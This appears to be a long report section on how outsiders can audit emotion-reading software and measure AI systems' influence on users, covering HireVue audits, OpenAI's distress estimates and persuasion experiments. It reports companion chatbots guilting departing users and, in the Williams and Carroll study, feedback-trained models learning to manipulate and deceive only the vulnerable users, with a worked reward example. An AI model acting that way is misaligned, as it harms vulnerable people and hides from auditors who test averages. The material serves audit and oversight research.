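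Oracles can therefore read some states they were not trained on, but this does not show that the examined model can access those states itself, because the training creates a separate reader. Singh and colleagues point out that a copy of a model reads the original's activations well because both use the same internal format, so its success is not evidence of introspection. An oracle can also reconstruct the conversation from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader could, without finding anything hidden.

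*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) improved the oracles' training and raised their score on the paper's new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often invented details, and some also tended to answer "no" by default. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle said "no" so often that its accuracy was only 50%. Yet it gave a sycophantic case a higher probability of "yes" than an ordinary one 83% of the time.

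Repeating the question helps filter out invented answers. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter, so an auditor would get no usable answer for the other four-fifths.

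## How could an outsider check a system that reads emotions?

Researchers who inject a concept into a language model know the right answer when they ask the model about it. Nobody checking a system that reads people's emotions has that advantage. An auditor could record the label the software gives to each of ten thousand faces and still not know how any of those people felt.

Emotion recognition software takes a face, a voice or a piece of writing and returns a label such as "happy", or a score. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes companies using it to assess job candidates, detect aggressive driving and measure how crowds react to products. (Chatbots can also estimate a user's mood without any separate emotion software.)

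### From a face to a decision

HireVue, an American company, sells video interview software that records candidates' answers to set questions and scores them on qualities such as composure. According to the psychologist Richard Landers's audit for HireVue (2020), trained evaluators watch recorded answers and rate them on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Engineers then train a model to predict the evaluators' average rating, and the model's prediction becomes a new candidate's score. In one use described in ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the highest-ranked candidates go on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a person reviews the rest.

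Errors can enter before the software does anything, because a nervous candidate may look calm, or a calm one tense. The evaluators also disagree with each other. Landers reports agreement of 0.48 to 0.72, depending on the quality being rated, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and considers this a bit low. Averaging the ratings hides this disagreement, because an answer that half the evaluators rate 1 and half rate 5 gets the same 3 as one that everyone rates 3.

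The training data can add errors of its own. Many early collections of faces consisted of still close-ups of people pretending to feel something, as Prégent explains in *Emotional privacy* (2026). Annotators who see only a close-up lack the context people normally rely on. In one well-known example, Serena Williams has just won the 2008 US Open, but with her mouth wide open and her eyes shut, she seems to be in terror. Newer collections use more video of spontaneous behaviour, but annotators still have to guess what the person felt.

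When people took a HireVue assessment twice, about five weeks apart on average, their two scores had an average correlation of 0.72. That is respectable for a psychological test, but a small change in score could still make a candidate near the cut-off pass one month and fail the next.

### Whose account of a feeling counts?

An auditor can check an emotion label by asking the person, asking observers, or measuring something physical such as heart rate. The results can conflict. Suppose a candidate says she was terrified during an interview, three recruiters who watched it call her relaxed, and her watch recorded a heart rate of 110. That heart rate fits terror, but it also fits excitement or a run up the stairs. If the software labels her "calm", whether the label counts as correct depends on whether the auditor checks it against her account or the recruiters'.

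People's reports of their own emotions can also be wrong. *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024) cites a workplace study by Kaur and colleagues in which software matched people's own reports less than 60% of the time. Kaur and colleagues doubted that those reports were ground truth, since people forget emotions, leave them out or are unsure what they feel. Howell and colleagues still want auditors to treat self-report as ground truth, for the ethical reason that people should have the final say about their own feelings. A company that overrules these reports should have better evidence than its annotators' impressions.

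The right standard also depends on what the vendor claims. Researchers in the field told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that their systems can only estimate how others might perceive a person's emotions or pick up broad trends in a population, and cannot assess what an individual feels. If HireVue claims only to predict how trained evaluators would rate an answer, those evaluators' ratings are the right standard. But EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission, said the company claimed to measure "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence", and agreement with evaluators cannot establish that it does.

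Software can agree closely with human annotators and still often misread what people say they feel. Suppose annotators' labels match people's own reports in 60 of 100 clips, and the software matches the annotators in 90. The vendor can truthfully advertise 90% agreement with human judges, but the software could match people's own reports in as few as 50 clips or as many as 70, depending on which ten clips it labels differently from the annotators. More training data labelled in the same way might raise the 90% figure, but it would also train the software to repeat the annotators' 40 mistakes.

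Posed photographs make the problem worse. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, point out that researchers often confuse how accurately people read feelings with how they respond to a face's appearance. If an actor who isn't angry poses as angry, everyone may agree on the label "angry", but it doesn't correctly describe the actor's feelings.

### How closely do faces follow feelings?

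Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the link is not *reliable* enough to diagnose an emotion, because angry people often don't scowl, nor *specific* enough, because people also scowl for other reasons. Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Software that treated scowls as anger would therefore miss about three-quarters of anger even if it detected every scowl, and it would mistake some other scowls for anger.

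Even professional actors don't make the same face for the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

Other researchers think that faces reveal more than this suggests. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos and choosing from 34 emotions to describe their reactions. When the researchers averaged the facial reactions to each video over enough people, they could predict the average reported feelings with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. *Deep learning reveals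 what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) reports 28 dimensions of facial expression, whose meanings were 63% preserved across six countries.

With only one person's recording, however, Cowen and colleagues' correlations fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. These were correlations with the average viewer's feelings, not that person's own, and a correlation of 0.26 means that the face accounts for about 7% of the variation. People's faces did predict their own reports better than other viewers' faces did, but the study could not determine how accurately. The conditions were also favourable, because participants had been told to use their faces expressively. The lead authors work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software, but they too conclude that facial movements are not diagnostic of underlying emotional states.

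So people disagree less about individuals than it appears from the debate. Averages over a crowd may be good enough to compare two events, as when the company Zenus told Hilton that puppies and ice cream had engaged people more than an open bar. But those averages are not evidence that the same software can identify how one job candidate feels.

### What an overall accuracy figure can hide

Software that works in one country can fail in another. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on Americans and applied it to Japanese participants, the correlation was 0.01, even though the model was predicting averages. The Japanese participants made many of the same expressions less intensely. Adjusting for each country's typical intensity raised the correlation to 0.67, but a vendor can make that adjustment only after collecting data in both countries.

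Differences between groups within one country matter too. Scientific American describes a test by Lauren Rhue using photographs of professional basketball players. Software from the Chinese company Face++ labelled Black players as angry twice as often as white players. Microsoft's software labelled Black players as contemptuous three times as often when the expression was ambiguous. In a study of photographs of members of the US Congress, researchers judged that 86% of the men and 91% of the women were smiling. Google's software labelled more than 90% of the women as smiling, but fewer than 25% of the men.

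A small group's results barely affect overall accuracy. If software reads emotions correctly 45% of the time for a group that makes up 2% of the people tested, and 70% of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is 69.5%. To notice the problem, an outsider would need separate results for each group and for conditions such as poor lighting.

### Looking for a rare state

When a state is rare, false alarms can outnumber true cases, as they would in a search for a few tampered-with conversations. Suppose that 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are in distress. The classifier has 90% *sensitivity* (it flags 90% of the users in distress) and 99% *specificity* (it does not flag 99% of the users who are not).

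| | In the state | Not in the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or 12%, are in the state. The classifier flags 1.13% of all users, so a company that reported this share as the rate of distress would overstate it more than sevenfold. Someone who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

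true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, here 1%. Putting in 1.1335%, 90% and 1% gives back 0.15%.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

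Simply counting the users flagged by the classifier in the example could not have produced these figures, because false alarms alone would come to about 1% of users. OpenAI must have used a method with a much lower false-alarm rate, checked the flagged cases or corrected the totals, but it does not say which. The table shows what the true shares would be if the published figures were uncorrected counts from a classifier with 90% sensitivity.

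| False alarms among unaffected users | True share if 0.15% are flagged | True share if 0.07% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.056% | Impossible |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.111% | 0.022% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.156% | 0.067% |

If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 unaffected users, it would flag more than 0.07% of users even if nobody had the condition. OpenAI did not publish this error rate, so the published estimates could be about right or several times too high.

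OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares it to testing for a rare disease, and its post warns that the estimates may change materially. OpenAI also says it wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. But the post gives no sensitivity, specificity or sample size for the user estimates. The experts' agreement rate of 71% to 77% is for whether ChatGPT's *replies* were desirable, not whether users were in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports only tests of the model's responses.

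To recompute the figures, an outsider would need:

- the guides, and the score at which a conversation counted as showing signs
- the week, the number of active users, and how OpenAI chose the conversations it analysed
- the number of users flagged, and any later checks or corrections
- clinicians' judgements of a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, made without seeing the classifier's result, and how often the clinicians agreed.

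Unflagged conversations are the hardest to check. In the example, 150 of the 988,665 users the classifier did not flag were missed cases, or about one in 6,600. An auditor who read the conversations of 1,000 unflagged users would probably find no missed cases and might wrongly conclude that there were none. Reading more of the conversations that scored just below the cut-off would be more efficient, but could miss people whose conversations scored very low.

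Even then, the auditor would have checked only signs in the text, which may not reflect the user's state. A novelist may write about suicide without being at risk, and a person at risk may ask ChatGPT only for recipes. A clinician who reads the chat has the same limitation, because they have not examined the user.

### An audit of HireVue and a dispute about its scope

In 2020, HireVue had its software audited by ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a customer, a researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

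ORCAA examined ready-made assessments for early-career candidates but not the custom assessments that HireVue builds for particular employers. In its report, ORCAA described this use as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because people learn more from difficult examples. But HireVue called it "a representative use case" in its press release (2021) and repeated the claim in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021). Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that turning the analysis into marketing undermined the legitimacy of the whole field.

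Access to the report was restricted too. Readers had to sign a legal agreement to see its eight pages, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. In a Fast Company article that Low (2021) reposted, the policy researcher Alex Engler objected that a company in HireVue's position can decline to give access to its data and models.

ORCAA's audit report says that HireVue had begun phasing out facial analysis before it announced the audit, and that older models would lose it only at their annual reviews. HireVue announced the audit on the same day that it said it would stop analysing candidates' faces, so it was easy to assume that the audit had caused the change.

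The audit did find a problem that outsiders would have struggled to see. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, at higher rates for some ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave very short answers more often. HireVue responded by having the algorithm score short answers too. This closed the gap in human review, but it does not show that the algorithm scores those answers fairly. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word that it had made the promised fixes.

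ORCAA reports that HireVue's software accurately predicts the scores that trained reviewers or established psychological tests would give, but publishes no accuracy figure. ORCAA did not test whether candidates who score well on adaptability are adaptable. People who avoid software interviews leave no scores to audit, and HireVue's Zuloaga told Fortune (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021) that their absence may have biased all of the company's data.

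Landers's separate audit covered more of HireVue's products. It drew on 983 pages of documents and 18 hours of meetings and review, and Landers took the assessments as a candidate would. He found the company's claims generally justified, but the evidence was thinner for its emotional intelligence games. Nobody had shown that the games gave consistent results, and the one meant to measure impulse control had not been validated against any existing measure. Landers says his conclusions are only as accurate as the information he received.

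### Asking the people whose faces it reads

Howell and colleagues examined MorphCast, a commercial emotion recognition service, without access to the company, by asking people how they felt. They gave 22 people in the United States a web form to use for about a week. Each time they used it, participants photographed their face and described their feelings before the form showed them MorphCast's labels and asked how accurate the labels were.

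In interviews afterward, one man said that MorphCast always labeled him neutral, whatever he felt. Others said they repeatedly got the labels "sad" or "disgust" when they felt neither. A man whose ordinary face was labeled "suspicious" worried about what would happen if the police saw such labels. Several participants thought the software did worse in dim light or when they wore glasses.

The study was a way of finding problems and did not measure how common they are, so it gives no error rate. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately designed the form to encourage scepticism. They also could not see why MorphCast made its mistakes. The labels may have changed the standard participants used to judge them. One woman decided that the software was not really wrong, because her resting face must look sad, and another began to doubt herself. Describing one's feelings before seeing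 the label keeps it from influencing that day's answer, but it may still influence the next day's.

### Certifying a system with full access

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, had full access to the system they assessed because they had rebuilt it themselves. The original was part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They assessed their version with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

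Full access revealed a problem missing from the original documentation. The rebuilt model chose the right label out of anger, fear, calm and surprise about 54% of the time, but it gave its chosen label a probability of only about 27%, barely above the 25% that each label would get from an even split.

The researchers then improved the model and its training data. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above their minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 78.7%. They count the higher confidence as a gain in reliability. But if both averages cover the same images, the model is overconfident, because its average confidence is more than 10 percentage points above its accuracy.

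The improved model passed the fairness check even though its accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.61%. The researchers could not find more training images of older people, and argued that older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the problem would have to be fixed before the model could be certified for other uses. They also used software to estimate the race, gender and age of the people in the original images, so mistakes in those estimates could affect the fairness results.

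This was a self-assessment of two of the catalogue's six areas, and the researchers say it does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. Full access did not solve the ground-truth problem either. They measured accuracy against the labels that came with the photographs, without asking the people photographed how they had felt.

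## How can a system's influence on its users be measured from outside?

A system's *influence* on a person is the difference between what the person does or believes with the system and what they would have done or believed without it. An auditor who confirms that a system reads people's moods correctly still doesn't know whether it changes what they do.

Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends a savings account to 1,000 customers, and 300 of them open one. If 300 would have opened one anyway, the chatbot did not change the total. If only 250 would have, it raised the share by five percentage points. The chat logs could be identical in both cases, so an auditor could not tell which was true by reading them.

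Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the chatbot. Researchers therefore assign people to two groups at random. Apart from chance, the two groups would have behaved alike, so the difference between them estimates the average influence:

average influence = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

"Without it" also needs a definition. A customer without the chatbot might phone the bank, read a comparison site or do nothing, and the chatbot's measured influence can differ depending on which of these it is compared with.

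Researchers can also randomise what the system promotes. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a random fifth of the catalogue was sponsored. If the promotion had no influence, about a fifth of the books they chose should have been sponsored, whatever their tastes.

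### Influence, selection and optimisation

An auditor might also want to know whether a system selects whom to influence, and whether somebody optimised it to influence people. An *influence model* is the part of a system, designed or learned, that predicts or selects what will change a person's behaviour or opinions. A system can influence people without an influence model or a goal of persuading anyone.

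In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that had no instruction to persuade, but could still offer facts and counterarguments, reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 11.6 points. This was not detectably different from the effect of a chatbot told to persuade. Only a version told to persuade without using evidence had a clearly smaller effect.

Messages can also be targeted at particular users without detectably influencing them. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), researchers removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Advertisers had aimed most of the presidential ads at their own party's supporters. Removing the political ads had no detectable effect.

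Whether somebody optimised a system for influence is the hardest of these questions to answer from outside, because the evidence is mostly in training objectives and company records. Outsiders can study the other two questions in four main ways.

| Method | Does it capture what real users see? | Can it measure the effect on them? | Who controls the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | No | No | Researchers |
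| Data donated by users | Yes | Not without a comparison group | Usually nobody |
| Browser tools | Yes | Yes, if researchers randomise | Researchers, within what the company sends |
| Experiments run with the company | Yes | Yes | The company and researchers together |

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps that offer chatbots as friends, partners or wellness coaches. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and a script then sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each used emotional manipulation, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving.

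The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the share to 31%.

These figures describe outputs, so to measure influence, the researchers built their own companion chatbot and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. When they said goodbye, it gave either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants who received the plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. Those told that the chatbot wanted to say one more thing before they left sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Those told that it existed solely for them sent 0.93 messages.

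People who sent more messages did not necessarily want to stay. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite to the chatbot.

The participants were also paid and had not talked to the companion before. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore its pleas. Neither part of the study shows that a company trained its app to do this. Longer sessions earn these companies money, but a model could also have learned from fiction to plead with people who say goodbye, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users.

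### Putting the same question through real accounts

A scripted account cannot show how often a situation arises in real use. De Freitas and colleagues used logs of real conversations to measure this, and found farewells in 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and 12% of those with Flourish. Users can donate such logs or install a browser extension that records what they see. Donated data include the effects of each person's real history with the system. But if anxious users get more flattering answers, the reason could be that they ask different questions.

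CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a Princeton University study that put the same election questions to ChatGPT through different people's accounts. In November 2026, 167 ChatGPT users in five US states with close Senate races installed an extension that asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers checked whether answers differed more between the two settings than within one. They also had two AI models rate the political slant of each answer without telling them whether it was personalised.

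Turning memory on changed the slant of the answers by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread) more than repeating the question did. The answers also moved 0.08 standard deviations toward the user's own party. This shift could be due to chance, although the researchers had found a similar one of 0.10 before the election.

The most visible change was in how often ChatGPT named a candidate. After the election, when users asked whom they *should have* voted for, given a priority such as childcare costs, it did so in 34 of 616 answers. Before the election, when they asked whom they should vote for, it had done so in 2 of 576. Half of the 34 answers came with memory on and half with it off, so ChatGPT had apparently become more likely to recommend candidates to everyone, regardless of personalisation.

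The Princeton test is good evidence about selection, because each user serves as their own comparison. It doesn't measure whether a slanted answer changes anyone's opinion.

### Reordering a feed without the company's help

A browser extension can also change what people see, which lets outsiders measure influence directly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that did this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024 and was published in *Science* in 2025.

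In one study, a browser extension intercepted each participant's feed as it loaded and sent it to a language model. The model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. In one experiment, the extension pushed posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed for a random half of the participants. In a parallel experiment, it added more of these posts. The intervention ran for a week after three days without changes, and 1,256 people completed the study.

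On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that these changes equal about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity, which sounds much larger than two degrees but describes the same result. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer such posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

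The participants' own reports would not have revealed the influence. Afterward, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and some of the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

The extension could rearrange only the posts that X had already chosen to send. To add hostile posts, the researchers had to borrow them from other participants' feeds. So the experiment shows that the amount of hostile content in a feed influences people, but it doesn't show how X's algorithm compares with a different algorithm choosing from all available posts. It also left out the phone app, because the extension worked only in a desktop browser.

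### Experiments that only the company can run

Replacing the ranking algorithm itself requires the company's cooperation. Meta cooperated on a group of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta said it had no authority to restrict the findings, but it was closely involved in choosing the research questions and methods.

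In Guess, Malhotra and colleagues' *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), randomly chosen volunteers saw the posts in their feeds newest first instead of in the order set by Meta's algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers found no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

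Meta changed the algorithm while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary emergency measures to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These measures altered the comparison group's feed, and the original paper did not report them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%.

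A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If 10% of the content in the chronological feed was untrustworthy, the share in the algorithmic feed was 5.9%. If the emergency measures had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 7.8%, only 22% less than the chronological feed. The real correction is probably smaller, because the measures took effect about six weeks into the three-month experiment and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

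Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that their findings might not hold under a different ranking system, but readers had no way of knowing that the system had changed during the study itself. Unlike the researchers, who had registered their plans in advance, platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its public image by changing an algorithm that it knows researchers are studying. They argue that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act could support independent audits, if properly enforced.

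Tom Cunningham (2023) also thinks the experiments that found no effect on attitudes were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to polarisation. The changes to Facebook's feed affected polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations in about six weeks. Polarisation has grown by 1.1 standard deviations nationwide, but an effect of 0.03 every six weeks would add up to that in under five years if none of it faded. Cunningham sees other reasons to doubt that social media contributed substantially.

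*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the Meta collaboration, again found no effect on attitudes. For three months, the researchers hid posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation for half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls the study good science but stresses how small the change was. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, from a feed that the emergency measures had already cleaned up.

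Exposure to these sources was also uneven. They supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of users saw from pages and groups. Estimates were less precise for the most exposed users, so the finding of no effect is least certain for them.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Chatbot experiments are easier to run independently, because researchers can rent a model and build their own interface. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, so merely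 talking to a chatbot could not explain the results.

The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points relative to that group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. The AI's measured influence depends on what would have happened without it. A campaign that used a chatbot to reach people it would otherwise have ignored would gain the full 14 points or so per conversation, while one that replaced its canvassers would gain only the difference between the chatbot's effect and theirs.

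The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters. Across the 13 kinds of persuader compared, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. An auditor could therefore predict influence from outputs to some extent, but only because experiments had already established the connection. Users could not have given the same warning, because their sense of how much their partner had made up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

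Effects on behaviour also matter, and they do not always match effects on opinions. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By then, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

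### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the researchers arranged persuasive conversations that ordinary users may never have. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

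Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

The covert chatbot could make its arguments only when economic policy came up, and some users may hardly have mentioned it in eight weeks, so this result does not show that covert arguments are weaker than open ones. The experiment measures how much a chatbot with this hidden instruction influences users in everyday use, which is what an overseer needs to know, but a topic that comes up more often could give a different result.

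An outside auditor would find a one-point effect very hard to detect. For a yes-or-no opinion that about half of people hold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 3.92 / d²

where d is the difference to detect, written as a fraction. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a test of a system with no influence would give a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

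| Effect to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 21 points | about 90 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 |

If the three groups in the eight-week experiment were equal, each had about 1,050 people. Comparing yes-or-no answers between groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. Finer rating scales and adjustments for people's earlier opinions can make smaller differences detectable. The study is strong evidence that the covert chatbot had a much smaller effect than the open conversation, but it cannot distinguish between a true effect of zero, one or three points.

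A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily include 80,000 of them in a test. It could therefore detect that a change to its chatbot shifts opinion by one percentage point, but outsiders could not. Among ten million voters, a shift of that size is 100,000 people.

The lack of visible AI persuasion is hard to interpret because few outsiders can detect small effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, there should be evidence of it working, and finds none. That is a reasonable argument against effects of 10 or 20 points across whole electorates, but a much weaker one against effects of one or two points.

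### Does sensing the user make a chatbot more persuasive?

A system that monitors its users could adapt its arguments to each of them. The evidence on whether this makes the arguments more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

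In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that could monitor the user's body. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations each with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size. They did not learn about this until halfway through. They wore the same headset throughout, so they could not see or feel when the model was receiving the data.

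In the first half, participants rated the sensing chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all conversations, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%).

The sensing may not have caused the difference, because when the model received the data, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In a pilot test, judges recognised emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the data and an instruction to use them, in 15% with the instruction alone and in 3% with the data alone. The main study had no condition with only the instruction. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, and a more assertive style might persuade people regardless of their heart rate. Giving the model the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate would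 have been a better comparison.

After the researchers disclosed the sensing, persuasiveness ratings fell and the sensing chatbot's advantage shrank to 0.3 points. Disclosure may have made people more resistant, but it always came halfway through, so they may just have been getting tired of arguing.

### When only a few users are susceptible

A model can learn to choose which users to influence without anyone designing it to. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, similar to thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

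Training can produce a model that manipulates only vulnerable users. Suppose an honest reply earns an average reward of 0.5 from any user, while a manipulative one earns 1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anybody else. A model that is always honest averages 0.5. One that always manipulates averages −0.96, so training quickly discourages it. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that manipulates only them averages 0.51. That advantage over honesty is small, but training can keep reinforcing it as long as the conversation contains some cue to who is vulnerable. The model then needs a user model that covers vulnerability, and it also acquires a learned influence model.

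The study used simulated users and 2024 models, so it shows that such targeting can develop but not how often it does in deployed chatbots. It still reveals a problem with testing for average effects. Suppose manipulation raises the share of vulnerable users who accept a piece of bad advice from 50% to 90% and affects nobody else. The average effect across all users is then 0.8 percentage points. By the formula above, an auditor would need about 61,000 people per group to detect it, but only about 25 per group if everyone in the test were vulnerable.

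The auditor would first have to know who the vulnerable users are. A scripted test of 200 conversations with typical users would include about four vulnerable ones, and even a clear pattern in four conversations could look like an accident. The auditor could test more efficiently by sending the same request from pairs of accounts that differ in one cue, such as whether the user mentions having nobody else to talk to. But the auditor has to guess which cues the model uses, and a test that varied only age and income would miss a model that had learned to recognise loneliness.

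## What does examining a model's internals add?

An auditor with access to a chatbot's activations could look directly for a representation of loneliness instead of guessing which cues mark a user as lonely. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the most extensive work of this kind on emotions. It examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 using activation directions for 171 emotion words, including "lonely".

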